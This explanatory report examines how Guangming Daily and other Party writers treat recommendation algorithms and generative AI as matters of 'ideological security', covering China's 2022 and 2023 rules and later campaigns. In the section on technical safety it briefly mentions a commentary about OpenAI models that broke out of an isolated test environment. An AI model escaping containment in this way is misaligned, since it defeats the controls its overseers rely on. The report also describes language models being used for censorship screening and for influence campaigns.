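# Guangming Daily on AI, Algorithms and Ideological Security

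## The newspaper and the idea of ideological security

*Guangming Daily* (光明日报) is a national newspaper that the Chinese Communist Party publishes for scholars, teachers, scientists and cultural workers. Some of its commentary covers recommendation algorithms, which choose what each user of an app sees next, and generative AI, which produces text, images and video on request. Its contributors worry about privacy, unfair prices and addiction, as writers elsewhere do. Some also worry that these technologies could weaken the Party's hold on ideas and values. Party writers call protecting that hold "ideological security" and treat it as part of national security.

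### A Party newspaper for intellectuals

The China Democratic League, one of the small parties that the Communists recognise, founded *Guangming Daily* in Beijing on 16 June 1949 with the approval of the Communist Party's Central Committee, according to a profile also titled *Guangming Daily* (2025, updated August 2026) by State Media Monitor, a project that classifies state media around the world. In 1957 Mao Zedong invited criticism of the Party, and the paper reported widely on the forums where people voiced it, as East View's *Guangming Ribao Digital Archive* recounts. In the Anti-Rightist Campaign that followed, the authorities labelled 18 of the paper's staff "rightists", including its editor-in-chief, Chu Anping, and put the paper under the supervision of two Party departments, according to Lingua Sinica's *Guangming Daily*.

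The Central Committee did not formally take over the paper's leadership until November 1982. In August 1994 it approved a plan that placed the newspaper directly under the committee, managed by the Central Propaganda Department (officially "Publicity Department" in English). Public money pays for at least part of the operation. State Media Monitor found a 2026 newsprint tender for about 106 million yuan that listed fiscal funds as the source.

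East View lists state agencies, universities, schools and the armed forces as readers of *Guangming Daily*. *Original Source*, a note by CSIS, an American think tank that translates Chinese policy writing, describes the paper as a platform for officials, academics and analysts. Scholars also have a professional reason to write for it. In its call for contributions, *“国家社科基金”专刊、专栏征稿启事* (2012), the National Planning Office of Philosophy and Social Science, which runs the state's social science fund, invited grant holders to present their results in 2,000 to 3,000 characters on a special page of the paper. Its stated aim was to raise the fund's authority and influence.

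On 11 May 1978, *Guangming Daily* published "Practice is the Sole Criterion for Testing Truth", the article that opened the debate before China's economic reforms. Hu Yaobang, a senior Party leader, had already reviewed the text, and an internal journal of the Central Party School had carried it the day before. State Media Monitor reads the affair as a sign that the paper was useful to one side of a dispute within the Party, which seems right. The episode suggests that a striking article in *Guangming Daily* may have a patron, rather than that its editors act independently.

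### How much a theory article weighs

Specialists on Chinese politics rank texts by who issued or approved them. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) sets out former CIA analyst Alice Miller's rule that a comment's authority depends on the rank of the institution that issues it. A piece by an individual scholar therefore has less authority than a commentary that a committee wrote or approved.

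*Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, gives a fuller ranking of Party texts by authority. Documents that the leadership approves collectively, such as Party Congress reports and five-year plans, rank highest. The drafters of a Congress report take in several thousand proposed revisions over a year. Among newspaper texts, editorials rank first, followed by articles by an unnamed "commentator" (评论员), then everything else. Wang documents this order for *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, and says only that it appears to hold for other outlets.

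A theory article in *Guangming Daily* is a long signed essay on doctrine or policy, and it falls in the lower part of this ladder. It still outranks an opinion piece in a commercial paper, because Party theory is *Guangming Daily*'s assigned subject and the paper puts its copy through several levels of political review. Wang describes the paper's editor as the Propaganda Department's Bureau of Theory. But a theory article doesn't have collective approval and binds nobody. A company can ignore a professor's essay on algorithms, at least until a regulator turns the idea into a rule.

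The author's post also affects how much weight an article deserves. Wang uses the label "semi-authoritative" for signed pieces by people with influence in the Party, such as an essay by the then head of the Party's history research office. He treats such an essay as one of probably several views under private discussion. An ordinary professor's article deserves less weight, and anyone who quotes one as "Beijing's position" overstates its authority by several levels.

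### Four kinds of text on one website

Most readers outside China encounter the paper through its website, Guangming Online (gmw.cn). The site carries four kinds of text under the same logo, and their value as evidence varies considerably.

Signed theory articles by academics and officials are the most useful of them for studying how the Party thinks about AI. Each one shows that Party editors found its author's argument fit for educated readers, but not that the leadership agrees. An argument is more likely to reflect a wider view when authors at different institutions make it, or when its wording later appears in a regulation. Some passages reveal little about the author, because officials and scholars show loyalty by repeating leaders' phrases word for word, a habit known in Chinese as *biaotai*. Wang also warns against counting how often a word occurs in one document; how far a phrase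 spreads across outlets is a better measure.

The paper's commentary column, 光明时评 ("Guangming Commentary"), carries shorter pieces tied to the news. Because of its name, readers may confuse it with the "commentator" articles that state an institution's view. On 28 October 2026 it ran *将“算法向善”落实落细* ("Putting 'algorithms for good' into practice"), a piece about delivery riders, pricing and data leaks by Zhang Shaolan, an assistant researcher at Hohai University (Zhang 2026). A column like this shows that the paper thought the subject timely and the opinion acceptable in print, but the opinion is still that of an outside academic.

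Guangming Online also makes its own material. For the national cybersecurity week in September 2026, it produced a series of short videos on AI ethics with Science Popularization China, a public education brand. One is Guangming Online's *2026网安周｜读懂AI决策逻辑，莫让算法推荐“牵着走”* (2026) ("Understand how AI decides; don't let recommendation algorithms lead you along"). The videos show what the site's staff wanted the public to learn, not what the newspaper printed. They are still unlikely to depart from the official line. Yang (2016), then the site's president, wrote in *网络科普“三贴近”的有益探索* that Guangming Online keeps in step with the propaganda plans of both the Party centre and the paper.

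The fourth kind is reposts, which the site copies from *People's Daily*, the state broadcaster CCTV, city newspapers and other outlets. Yang's remark also covered collecting news from elsewhere, so a repost shows that Guangming's web editors thought the text worth passing on. But the author wrote for another outlet, which commissioned the text and carried out the political review.

An essay on the Guangming site can easily be mistaken for a *Guangming Daily* article when it comes from another newspaper. On 1 December 2026 the site's theory channel posted "Speed up the building of a safe and controllable system for AI development" by Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences. The page has the Guangming logo at the top and the name of a Guangming web editor at the bottom. However, a small line under the headline gives the source as *People's Daily*, and the text is People's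 Daily's *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026). The "author" field in the page's metadata holds the web editor's name, so citation software could credit the essay to the person who posted it.

Headlines are also an unreliable guide to a text's authority. Ten weeks after Guangming Online's video about not letting algorithms lead you along, the site posted a text from People's Daily with nearly the same title, *莫被算法牵着走* (2026). The text is a letter from a reader in Taiyuan about elderly villagers and AI-made soap operas. Although People's Daily is the most authoritative newspaper in the country, the letter has about as much authority as any other reader's letter.

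The rule for attributing an article is to read the source line (来源) before the byline. 光明日报 in the source line indicates the newspaper, and a print date and page number at the foot of the text confirm it. 光明网 alone indicates the website. Any other name means the article is a repost, whatever logo the page carries.

### What ideological security means

The clearest definition available in English comes from Tang Aijun, a researcher at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. Tang's *Ideological Security in the Framework of the Overall National Security Outlook* (2019) adapts the wording of China's National Security Law. It defines ideological security as the condition in which the state's dominant ideology is relatively safe from internal and external threats, together with the ability to keep it that way. This is a signed article by one scholar in an academic journal, but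 its main terms come from the law and from speeches by Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary.

The "overall national security outlook" in Tang's title is a doctrine that Xi announced on 15 April 2014. Older Chinese thinking about security centred on armies and foreign states, but Xi's doctrine also covers dangers at home. It puts the fields of security in order, with the security of the people as the aim, political security as the fundamental principle and economic security as the foundation. Military, cultural and societal security serve as guarantees, and international security as a support.

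That list does not name ideology, and Chinese scholars have disagreed about where it belongs. Some place it under cultural security, which Tang considers incomplete at best. He cites the Central Committee's statement that ideological security is an important part of political security, whose core is the survival of the regime and its system, and concludes that it connects the political and cultural fields. The classification matters because better films and schoolbooks might address a drift in public values if it is a cultural problem, whereas treating it as a political problem groups it with threats to the regime.

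Tang offers three tests of whether a state's dominant ideology is secure. It has to lead and control rival currents of thought, most people have to identify with it, and the rulers have to command the institutions that spread it. A state could fail the third test by losing control of those institutions, even if no citizen changed their mind. Tang does not discuss algorithms, but he includes the platforms and vehicles that spread ideology among the things that can threaten it. A private company's recommendation system would seem to be one of these.

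He sees a foreign threat in Western ideas of free markets, electoral democracy and human rights, which he regards as instruments for overthrowing Party rule. At home he names the growing variety of opinions and what he calls the challenge of market profit-seeking, which erodes collectivist values. He proposes an early-warning system that would measure how far people identify with official values and trust the Party's rule, and would also track political disputes, rumours, radical comments and complaints. The concept is therefore wide enough to include ordinary grumbling online.

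### Three neighbouring terms

Cultural security, the wider official category, covers national culture, values and identity. It overlaps with ideological security where values bear on the Party's right to rule. An app that filled children's feeds with foreign cartoons until they lost interest in Chinese stories would be a cultural worry, while one that spread the case for multi-party elections would be an ideological worry.

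Information security means protecting data and networks from theft, leaks and tampering. Zhang cites a criminal case, unrelated to ideology, in which one defendant illegally obtained more than 600 million items of personal information.

The technical safety of AI is about whether a system works reliably and stays under human control. The *People's Daily* essay on "safe and controllable" AI deals with this kind of safety. It lists invented answers, misuse of data, deepfakes and loss of control as risks, proposes adversarial testing and continuous monitoring, and never mentions ideological security. *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* ("Riding the fine horse of AI well"; Meng, 2026), another *People's Daily* text that Guangming Online reposted, also deals with technical safety. It is a commentary about OpenAI models that broke out of an isolated test environment.

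An AI system can be technically safe without being ideologically secure, and vice versa. A chatbot that accurately summarises the arguments for a free press when asked may be technically sound and still count as an ideological risk, while one that recites Party doctrine but invents court cases has a technical fault rather than an ideological one. Chinese texts often use the same word, 安全, for both safety and security, so readers have to infer the meaning from context.

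### How a recommender ranks, and why the Party cares

A recommendation algorithm gives each item a score and sorts the items by it. When someone opens a video app, the software predicts how they will respond to each candidate clip, based on what they watched before and for how long. Suppose the platform wants to maximize viewing time, and the software predicts 40 seconds for a cooking clip, 25 for a football clip and 8 for a news report. The clips appear in that order. If the viewer watches the cooking clip to the end, the prediction for the next cooking clip goes up. Now suppose the platform adds 20 points to every news report. The report scores 28 and moves ahead of the football clip, though the viewer's tastes have not changed. Real systems combine many such predictions, but the order always depends on a goal that somebody chose. Guangming Online makes this point in its video, explaining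 that short-video apps optimize for viewing time, shopping apps for orders, and social apps for how often people open them.

After a few months of this cycle, users may end up in what Chinese writers call an information cocoon (信息茧房), where they see mostly more of what they already like or believe. Liu (2026), in *每个人都应有不被算法支配的自由* ("Everyone should have the freedom not to be ruled by algorithms"), a *Beijing Youth Daily* commentary that Guangming Online reposted, cites a survey of 1,343 young people. Of these, 92.8% felt troubled by algorithms that "dominate" them, and 62.1% most disliked the constant recommendation of similar content. These figures measure annoyance and don't show whether the respondents' views had narrowed.

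For the Party, the cocoon also makes it harder to reach people with what it calls public opinion guidance (舆论引导), the practice of steering what the public discusses, and how, through media and platforms. At a 2016 conference on news work, Xi declared that media run by the Party and government "must carry the party surname", in Wang's translation. An editor at such an outlet can put a leader's speech on the front page. An app with personal feeds has no common front page, and a user who never lingers on political news may see hardly any. A scoring formula now partly determines what people see first, and the 2022 rules made that formula subject to regulation.

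## Recommendation algorithms and the rules of 2022

On 25 January 2019, Xi Jinping led the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, to the new media offices of *People's Daily* for a study session on the future of the media. *Xi urges greater use of new media* (Xu and Cao, 2019) lists better guidance of public opinion among the session's goals. Xi asked news organisations to try out AI in gathering, producing and distributing news. He also gave the Party its formula for recommendation algorithms, 用主流价值导向驾驭“算法” ("steer 'algorithms' with mainstream values"). The verb 驾驭 originally meant driving horses. Mainstream values are those the Party endorses, above all the official "core socialist values".

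Xi's reason was that the audience had moved online. China had 802 million internet users, 98.3% of them on phones, according to the speech as reprinted in *支书参阅* (2019), a bulletin for student Party secretaries at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. News apps and social media had become the first source of information for many officials and citizens, especially the young. Xi repeated a saying that people used to look for information and now information looks for people. Party outlets were to adopt the new technology under the usual political conditions. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) quotes Xi's demand for the correct political direction, guidance of public opinion and values.

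### The argument against recommenders

The fullest versions of the argument built on Xi's formula appeared in the academic journal 马克思主义研究 ("Marxism Studies"), not in *Guangming Daily*. *推荐算法影响下主流意识形态传播的挑战及应对策略* (2024), by Jiang Junming of Jiangsu University, discusses the challenges that recommenders pose to official ideology. *用主流价值导向驾驭算法的内在动因、本质透视与实践路径* (2024), by Wan Xinrong of Sun Yat-sen University, begins its title with the formula. Both authors teach in schools of Marxism and had grants from the state's social science fund, and Wan's project took its name from Xi's sentence. The articles appeared two years after the recommendation rules. They show how Party theorists justify such rules, but the drafters may have had other reasons.

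Jiang's argument starts with editors and reporters, who used to decide which stories reached the public. In China they were often Party members who worked under a Party branch. Jiang calls them gatekeepers, a term from the psychologist Kurt Lewin, and argues that software has taken over much of their job.

Platforms earn more when people click and stay, so their software favours gossip and novelty, while official content often lands in the user's "not interested" column and drops out of the feed. Jiang sees a conflict of principle between official communication, which starts from what the Party needs to convey, and recommenders, which start from what the user already likes. On this view, software that treats official content like any other isn't neutral, since Party editors had a duty to favour it. A *People's Daily* commentary that Jiang quotes, published seven months before Xi's speech,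 made the related argument that every line of code and every interface carries a value judgement. Su Hua, a co-founder of the video app Kuaishou, agrees, and blames an algorithm's flaws on flaws in the values of the people behind it. The trade paper China Electronics News quotes his remarks in *新规将算法装入监管“笼子”* (2022).

Users in information cocoons then find others with the same tastes and form circles that ignore or reject anything from outside. Jiang fears that people in separate circles will no longer share the beliefs that official ideology is supposed to give them. The only supporting statistic, a 5 to 8% chance of meeting an opposing view on social media, is second-hand.

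Official messages reach fewer people as a result. Wan attributes part of the loss to a feedback loop in which content with high traffic gets priority in the next round of distribution. A clip that gets many early clicks is shown to more people and gets more clicks, while a policy report that starts slowly doesn't get this boost. *People's Daily*, Xinhua, CCTV News and 31 provincial-level governments have all opened accounts on platforms such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. They now compete for attention in a system that a private company runs, and by Tang's tests of ideological security, that dependence is a problem even if every clip on Douyin is patriotic.

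Jiang and Wan both think that opacity makes matters worse. Jiang argues that users cannot tell why they were shown an item and the authorities can hardly control the process, which gives cover to "historical nihilism", the Party's name for accounts of history that undermine its own. Wan worries that online opinion leaders exploit the same opacity and that foreign forces might use the resulting quarrels for political agitation.

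Neither article tests any of this, for example by comparing how many people official news reached before and after personal feeds arrived. Jiang also weakens the case by admitting that official communication had long worked poorly because it was one-way, slow, repetitive and solemn. If so, people may have lacked interest all along, and recommenders may have revealed this because apps record every skipped item, which printed newspapers could not do. Jiang adds that when messages fail to spread, officials push out more of the same, which makes part of the public resentful.

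Jiang also wants to keep recommenders, and the article has a section on their uses. They could match each policy to the people it affects, choose between text and video for each user, and give early warning when public anger builds. Jiang thinks what matters is who sets the goal, and therefore proposes that platforms give official content more weight in the score. When a user's thinking seems to have become fixed, the platform would automatically push a set amount of content that the user "doesn't like". Wan suggests priority distribution, pop-up windows and pinned posts.

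Wan is unusually frank that steering algorithms is about power as well as curing addiction or bias, and lists three kinds: leadership, management and "discourse power" (话语权), the ability to set the terms of public discussion. Wan also wants people to have the right to see, correct and delete data about themselves, and doesn't treat this as conflicting with the first aim. The rules of 2022 also combine both aims.

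### The recommendation provisions

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, released draft rules for recommendation algorithms on 27 August 2021 and took comments until 26 September. DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy, records these dates in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021). That September, the CAC and eight other departments gave themselves about three years to build a full system of algorithm governance, according to a Chinese article that CSIS translated. The CAC issued the final provisions jointly with the ministries for industry and public security and the market regulator, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. The official Chinese text has 35 articles, and DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management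 Provisions* (2022) is a complete English version.

Between August and December, the drafters added core socialist values to the list of purposes in Article 1. They also added protections for old people and a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition, but dropped a clause against discriminatory user tags.

Under Article 6, providers have a general duty to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", an official phrase for upbeat and loyal content. Article 11 is more specific. It requires platforms to set up ways for staff to intervene manually, and to actively present content that fits mainstream values on front pages, trending searches, topic lists and pop-up windows. The article doesn't prescribe a method, so a company could raise the score of official news or let an editor pin it to the top.

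Article 14 prohibits many of the same techniques when they serve other ends. Providers may not hide information, recommend it excessively, manipulate rankings or control trending searches in order to influence public opinion or evade supervision. Whether a platform may override its software's ranking therefore depends on whose purpose the change serves. If a film studio paid a platform to remove a scandal from its trending list, the platform would break Article 14, but staff who moved a report on a Party congress to the top of the same list would be following Article 11.

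Article 13 also requires platforms to have a permit to carry news, bans them from generating fake news, and allows them to distribute news only from organisations on a state-approved list. A news recommender therefore ranks only items from approved organisations.

The provisions never use the term "information cocoon". Article 12 comes closest to the idea, encouraging platforms to vary what users see and make their ranking rules easier to understand. DigiChina's translation of the article mentions "content de-weighting", but the Chinese term, 去重, normally means removing duplicates. Article 12 has no penalty attached, so the law only weakly addresses the worry that takes up so much of the theoretical writing.

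Algorithm filing is compulsory for services with "public opinion properties" or the capability for "social mobilization", which must also undergo a security assessment. The provisions define neither phrase. Within ten working days of launch, a provider must submit its name, the algorithm's type and area of use, a self-assessment and the information it plans to make public. If the documents are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the company must display. The list of required items doesn't mention source code, though it ends with "other such information". Formally, this is registration rather than licensing, because Article 25 gives incomplete documents as the only ground for refusal.

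The chapter on users' rights resembles European consumer law. Providers must tell users that they use recommendation algorithms and explain the basic principles. Article 17 requires them to offer either an option without personal targeting or a convenient way to switch recommendations off, and to let users delete the tags the company has attached to them. Providers must also protect children from addiction and from content that could lead them to unsafe behaviour.

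The provisions can extend well beyond media to protect workers and shoppers because Article 2 defines recommendation broadly enough to include the software that dispatches delivery riders. Companies that assign work by algorithm must respect workers' rights to pay and rest, and must improve how they allocate orders and calculate pay, hours and rewards. Article 21 prohibits unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits, such as charging a regular guest more than a newcomer for the same hotel room.

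The penalties don't put one kind of duty above the other. Article 31 allows fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for breaches that include failing to offer the off switch, failing to file and manipulating rankings. Regulators can impose the fine only if no other law covers the breach and either the company refuses to correct it or the case is serious. Article 32 covers the duties to promote mainstream values, as well as those to workers, consumers, children and old people. It sets no fine of its own and refers regulators to other laws and rules. Because 100,000 yuan is trivial for a large platform, the pressure to comply is more likely to come from regulators' other powers over the company.

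### The deep synthesis provisions

Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound or video. The CAC and the two ministries issued rules for it in November 2022, this time without the market regulator, and the rules took effect on 10 January 2023. The definition in the official Chinese text also covers question-and-answer dialogue, so it includes chatbots as well as the deepfakes people associate with the term.

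Labelling is the best-known duty. Providers must mark everything their service generates, without interfering with its use. If the output might mislead the public, as with a cloned voice, a swapped face or text that imitates a human writer, they must also add a conspicuous label. Nobody may remove or hide these marks.

Other articles control who can publish and what they can publish. A provider must verify each user's real identity, for example through a phone number or identity card, and may not let unverified users publish. It must review both what users enter and what the system produces. Providers and users may not make or spread fake news, and anyone who reposts synthetic news must take it from an approved source. Services that can shape opinion or mobilise people, and the companies that supply them with the technology, must file their algorithms under the 2022 procedure.

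Article 4 states the political duty more explicitly than the recommendation provisions do, requiring the correct political direction, the correct guidance of public opinion and correct values. The last requirement is easy to miss in English because Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* translates it as "generalized values". The protections for individuals are weaker. People can complain to the provider, and anyone who edits another person's face or voice must first obtain that person's separate consent.

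### What the press made of the rules

Four searches found no *Guangming Daily* commentary on the recommendation provisions, and they did not cover the deep synthesis provisions. The paper may well have published on both, but it is unclear which duties it stressed in 2022. Other Chinese outlets did comment, and they emphasized different points.

Xinhua, the state news agency, put control of content first. Its *China to implement new regulation on algorithm recommendation services* (2022) opened with illegal and harmful information, then moved to fake news and unauthorised sources. China Daily, a state newspaper in English, paid more attention to users. Its comment *Taming of algorithms on the horizon* (2022) mentioned national security and individual rights together. In March another comment, *Regulation on algorithms must have teeth*, criticised most apps for hiding the switch to turn off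 recommendations deep in their settings. In May *'Black box' algorithms must be bust open* (2022) presented a new CAC campaign against the misuse of algorithms as a defence of people's rights. China Daily writes largely for foreigners, which may partly explain its emphasis on users.

China Electronics News interviewed an expert, Zheng Hao, who explicitly proposed checking algorithms for ideological risks, as well as risks to fairness and ethics, from design through to use. Zheng's audit criteria were more ordinary: fairness, transparency and collecting no more data than necessary. The article began with familiar complaints about unfair prices, rigged trending lists and addictive apps.

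Xiong Jie, an IT professional, welcomed the off switch most warmly, in an article for the online outlet Guancha (观察者网) on 2 March 2022. CSIS translated the article, which has no connection with *Guangming Daily*, as *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*. Xiong believed the provisions were the first law anywhere to place specific limits on recommendation algorithms. The article mentions mainstream values and positive energy once, in passing. Its examples of political manipulation are all foreign. They include Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and the Brexit referendum, where Xiong treats a much disputed claim about the firm Cambridge Analytica as fact.

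Xiong's doubts were practical. An illegal post proves that a platform's checks have failed, but a recommender's effects only show up in statistics covering many users over a long time, so a regulator can't easily tell whether a company has really audited it. The switch was also little use to people who couldn't find it. TechNode's *Recommendation algorithms for Chinese apps can now be turned off* (2022) reported that Douyin, Baidu, Taobao and WeChat offered one, yet Xiong took some time to find it in several large apps, even when looking for it. The article suggested copying Europe's data protection law and making companies ask for permission before they personalise anything.

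Xiong also tested what happened after turning off personal recommendations on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. The "Select" page showed no more than three new items a day, kept repeating old answers, and included nothing from the site's own list of popular questions. Xiong suspected that Zhihu was making the unpersonalised service dull so that users would turn recommendations back on. This was one person's rough count on one app, but it points to a gap in Article 17, which guarantees users a way to turn off personal recommendations without setting a standard for what they get instead.

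Critics abroad paid more attention to the articles that Xiong passed over. *What China's Sweeping Algorithm Regulation means for Digital Governance Globally* (Bundtzen, 2022) describes the regulation as an attempt to cement control of online discourse and accuses China of "hijacking" the reasoning behind digital governance elsewhere. Articles 6, 11 and 13 support the point about control. The hijacking charge goes too far if it means that the user protections are only a pretext, because companies did install the switch and Chinese writers pressed them to make it usable. But those protections apply against companies. Users can turn off an app's personal recommendations, delete the tags behind them and report the company to the CAC, while no article gives anyone the right to refuse the official content that Article 11 puts on the front page.

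## 2023 to 2025: generative AI, monitoring and platform ranking

The 2022 rules left the large platforms privately owned and specified what their owners should promote. Wang Jin (2023), an editor at *Guangming Daily*, proposed in *新技术变革下意识形态治理研究* ("Governing ideology amid new technological change") that the state should also own more of the technology. Wang Jin was also a doctoral student in law at Jilin University, and the article is personal scholarship, not a statement of the newspaper's position. It appeared in early 2023 in 马克思主义研究, where Jiang and Wan published a year later. It covers big data and recommendation algorithms but not generative AI, as ChatGPT had come out only a few months earlier.

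### An editor's case for owning the technology

Following Marx, Wang Jin counts science and technology among the productive forces, which have no class character of their own. In Wang's view, the Frankfurt School, a group of German Marxist thinkers, wrongly blamed technology for the harm that capital does with it. Wang, like Jiang, therefore does not want to abolish recommendation algorithms and cares more about who owns and writes them.

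Wang Jin sees three problems: "instability", "asymmetry" and "rupture". Instability comes from new media, where anyone with a phone can publish as well as read, so official ideology loses some of its authority. As a warning, Wang Jin points to the Soviet Union, where the party clung to an outdated system of control while Western stations such as Radio Free Europe broadcast into the socialist bloc. Wang Jin cites a memoir by Vladimir Kryuchkov, a former head of the KGB, who blamed outside forces for the Soviet collapse. But Kryuchkov wrote it in prison and had a strong motive to blame outsiders, and Wang Jin does not try to separate the effect of the broadcasts from the country's other problems.

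Wang Jin argues that technology changes ideology more easily than ideology steers technology, which gives the leading technological power an advantage. A recent example is the war in Ukraine, when American companies cut off supplies to Russia and restricted its state media. Wang Jin concludes that China must master the core technology before it can steer algorithms with mainstream values. This seems right about chips and foreign platforms, but less so about domestic recommendation algorithms, because the CAC can already tell Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, what to put on its trending list, regardless of who made the servers.

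Wang Jin uses "rupture" to mean a mismatch between the economy and the ideas that are supposed to go with it. Under central planning, collectivist ideas suited state ownership. China's economy now needs private capital and new technology to grow, and both may carry what Wang Jin calls ideological "bacteria".

A few large platforms, most of them private or foreign-funded, hold enormous amounts of data about people, companies and public bodies. Wang Jin's most distinctive remedy is for state-owned enterprises to lead the building of data exchanges and enter the data industry, which would strengthen the basis for "the Party managing data" (党管数据). Wang also wants state and private companies to develop core technology together. None of this appears in the 2022 rules, which regulate what platforms do but not who owns them.

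Wang Jin also wants the Party to lead technological innovation directly, partly by placing reliable managers in technology companies. Because engineers bring their own values to the code, Wang Jin wants their university courses to explain the value choices behind technology and produce graduates who are "both red and expert", an old Party phrase for political loyalty combined with skill. For everyone else, Wang Jin recommends gentler persuasion, with propagandists studying different audiences, answering the questions people are asking and bringing official ideology into daily life.

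### AI as a monitor

In mid-2023 the government issued interim measures for generative AI. They require services to uphold core socialist values and train their models on data from lawful sources, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system*. Theorists then extended the argument about recommendation algorithms to chatbots. In *生成式人工智能的意识形态隐喻及其具象化风险应对* (2025), an article on generative AI and ideological risk, Yang Xiaotong of Zhejiang University argued that ideology can enter through a system's interface, training data and model design, and through deepfakes. Yang published in the same journal as Wang Jin.

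An article published under the *Guangming Daily* name on 23 June 2024 gave AI a more useful role, as a tool for protecting cultural security. This account relies on a short English summary, Chinascope's *Guangming Daily: The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Security Governance*, because the Chinese original was not available. Chinascope credits the newspaper but links to the website's theory channel, so the article may not have appeared in print.

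According to Chinascope, the article says AI profoundly affects cultural security and how the state governs it. AI systems can continuously collect material from social media and elsewhere, analyse how cultural trends spread, and spot risks early. By the end of 2023, systems in China could examine about 100,000 sensitive items related to cultural security every day, and about 80% were handled promptly.

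These figures are hard to use because they have no source beyond the words "statistics show", and the summary doesn't explain what makes an item sensitive or whether "handling" means deleting a post, reporting its author or merely filing it. If the numbers are right, about 20,000 items a day did not get timely handling. The total is surprisingly small. Wang Jin puts China's internet population at around a billion, so that is about one sensitive item a day for every 10,000 users. Either the category was narrow or the figure covered only some of the systems in use.

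A leaked dataset gives a better idea of how such monitoring might work. According to Global Voices, it contains 133,000 pieces of content, with prompts that instruct a language model to classify and rank sensitive material under 38 headings, from "culture" and "sports" to more political subjects. A keyword filter catches a banned name but misses a widely understood nickname or historical comparison, which a language model has a better chance of catching. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, expects models trained on such instructions to make state control of information much more efficient and finer-grained. Nobody has established where the dataset came from, and nothing connects it with the systems in the June 2024 article.

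Global Voices regards all this as censorship and thinks it is becoming more active. Human censors used to remove posts after publication, whereas a chatbot trained to avoid a subject never produces the text. As an example, Global Voices cites Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, who compared two versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. When asked about territorial disputes in the South China Sea, the earlier version gave a detailed answer with a slight official slant. The May 2025 update gave less detail and defended China's position more firmly.

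Officials justify the same controls as defence. Wang Jin quotes Xi's warning that once the front of ideas and public opinion falls, the other lines of defence are hard to hold. In November 2025 Xi told a Politburo study session that China needed better long-term mechanisms for governing cyberspace. Beijing Review's *Fact Check* reports that the Ministry of State Security has called AI a potential "ideological instigator". The ministry fears that someone could use AI to produce masses of emotional posts during a public controversy and pass them off as public opinion.

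That danger is real. Global Voices cites an OpenAI report on Chinese actors who used the company's models to write anti-American comments in Spanish for Latin American users. But the danger doesn't justify all that officials want to do about it. To expose a fake crowd, an investigator needs to know who controls the accounts and whether they act together. A system that looks for culturally sensitive content will also flag sincere posts by real people, as would Tang's early-warning system, and it is censorship when the authorities suppress those posts.

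Some Party writers also recommend using abroad the methods that the ministry fears at home. Cai, in *Beijing’s official messaging needs AI, algorithms to counter Western media*, reports on a page of expert opinion in *People's Daily*. One contributor, Tang Jingtai of Fudan University, proposed using social media algorithms to work Chinese content into foreign users' daily feeds so that it would seem "less foreign and more natural".

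### The campaign of November 2024

The CAC and three other agencies issued a notice on 12 November 2024 that opened a campaign against "typical problems" with platform algorithms. The first problem listed was repetitive recommendation that creates "information cocoons", a term the 2022 provisions did not use. The notice also covered rigged trending lists, the treatment of delivery workers and price discrimination against loyal customers. Li (2024), in *Beijing renews crackdown on Chinese tech companies’ use of algorithms*, noted that companies would also have to promote "healthy content" to protect children and old people.

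Companies had until 31 December to examine and correct themselves. Officials would verify the results in January and finish a deeper assessment by 14 February 2025, according to The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues*.

The notice came with a checklist showing what officials looked for. According to the law firm Guantao's guide to complying with the campaign, the checklist's four headings on cocoons and addiction are users' choice of interests, the management of user tags, the results of anti-addiction measures and the protection of personal information. A company could satisfy all four by giving users better controls. None of them covers how many different subjects or opinions a feed should contain.

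### The Nanning session

On 30 March 2025, six weeks after the campaign's deadline, more than 300 officials, editors and executives met in Nanning, in southern China, for a session called "Adhere to mainstream value guidance, promote algorithms for good" during the annual China Internet Media Forum. A CAC bureau organised the session, and Guangming Online ran it with Douyin.

Guangming Online then covered the event as news in *今天，我们需要什么样的互联网算法* (2025) ("What kind of internet algorithms do we need today?"). The report openly states Guangming Online's part in the session, but it quotes only company executives and claims that the guests agreed unanimously on the need to make technology both clever and kind. It is a good record of what companies wanted the regulator to hear, but it gives little reliable evidence of whether their changes worked.

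The most concrete figures came from Weibo's chief executive, Wang Gaofei. Among the top ten topics on Weibo's trending list, the number hosted by media organisations rose by 90% from the first half of 2024 to the second. Over the whole year, 96% of the current-affairs topics that trended came from the media. The 90% has no base figure, so the absolute increase is unknown. Platforms are allowed to distribute news only from approved organisations, which makes the 96% less surprising.

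Wang Gaofei also explained that in 2024 Weibo set up a scheme with media organisations to get more "positive energy" topics onto the trending list and give them extra traffic. Media accounts can label their posts, for example as "original", "rumour correction", "themed propaganda" or "official response", and Weibo uses the labels to give original content extra weight in recommendations. The scheme is one way to carry out the 2022 duty to feature mainstream content, and it lets publishers help decide which posts qualify.

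Weibo did not disclose the size of the weight, but a hypothetical example shows how it could change the ranking. Suppose the software scores a comedian's post at 0.8 and a newspaper's at 0.6. If the newspaper's label multiplies its score by 1.5, its post rises to 0.9 and moves ahead of the comedian's. Readers see only the final order and may conclude that the newspaper's post was more popular.

However, multiplying a post's score does little if hardly anyone wants to read the post. A dull policy notice with a score of 0.1 rises only to 0.15. The platform would have to add a large fixed bonus or pin the notice by hand to put it at the top. A moderate multiplier therefore favours official content that already has some appeal, and gives newspapers a reason to write more interesting posts.

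China Daily's *Algorithm discussion goes viral* (2025) reported that a topic about algorithms appeared on Weibo's list of top searches that Sunday. This is weak evidence of public interest, because Weibo runs the list and took part in the session.

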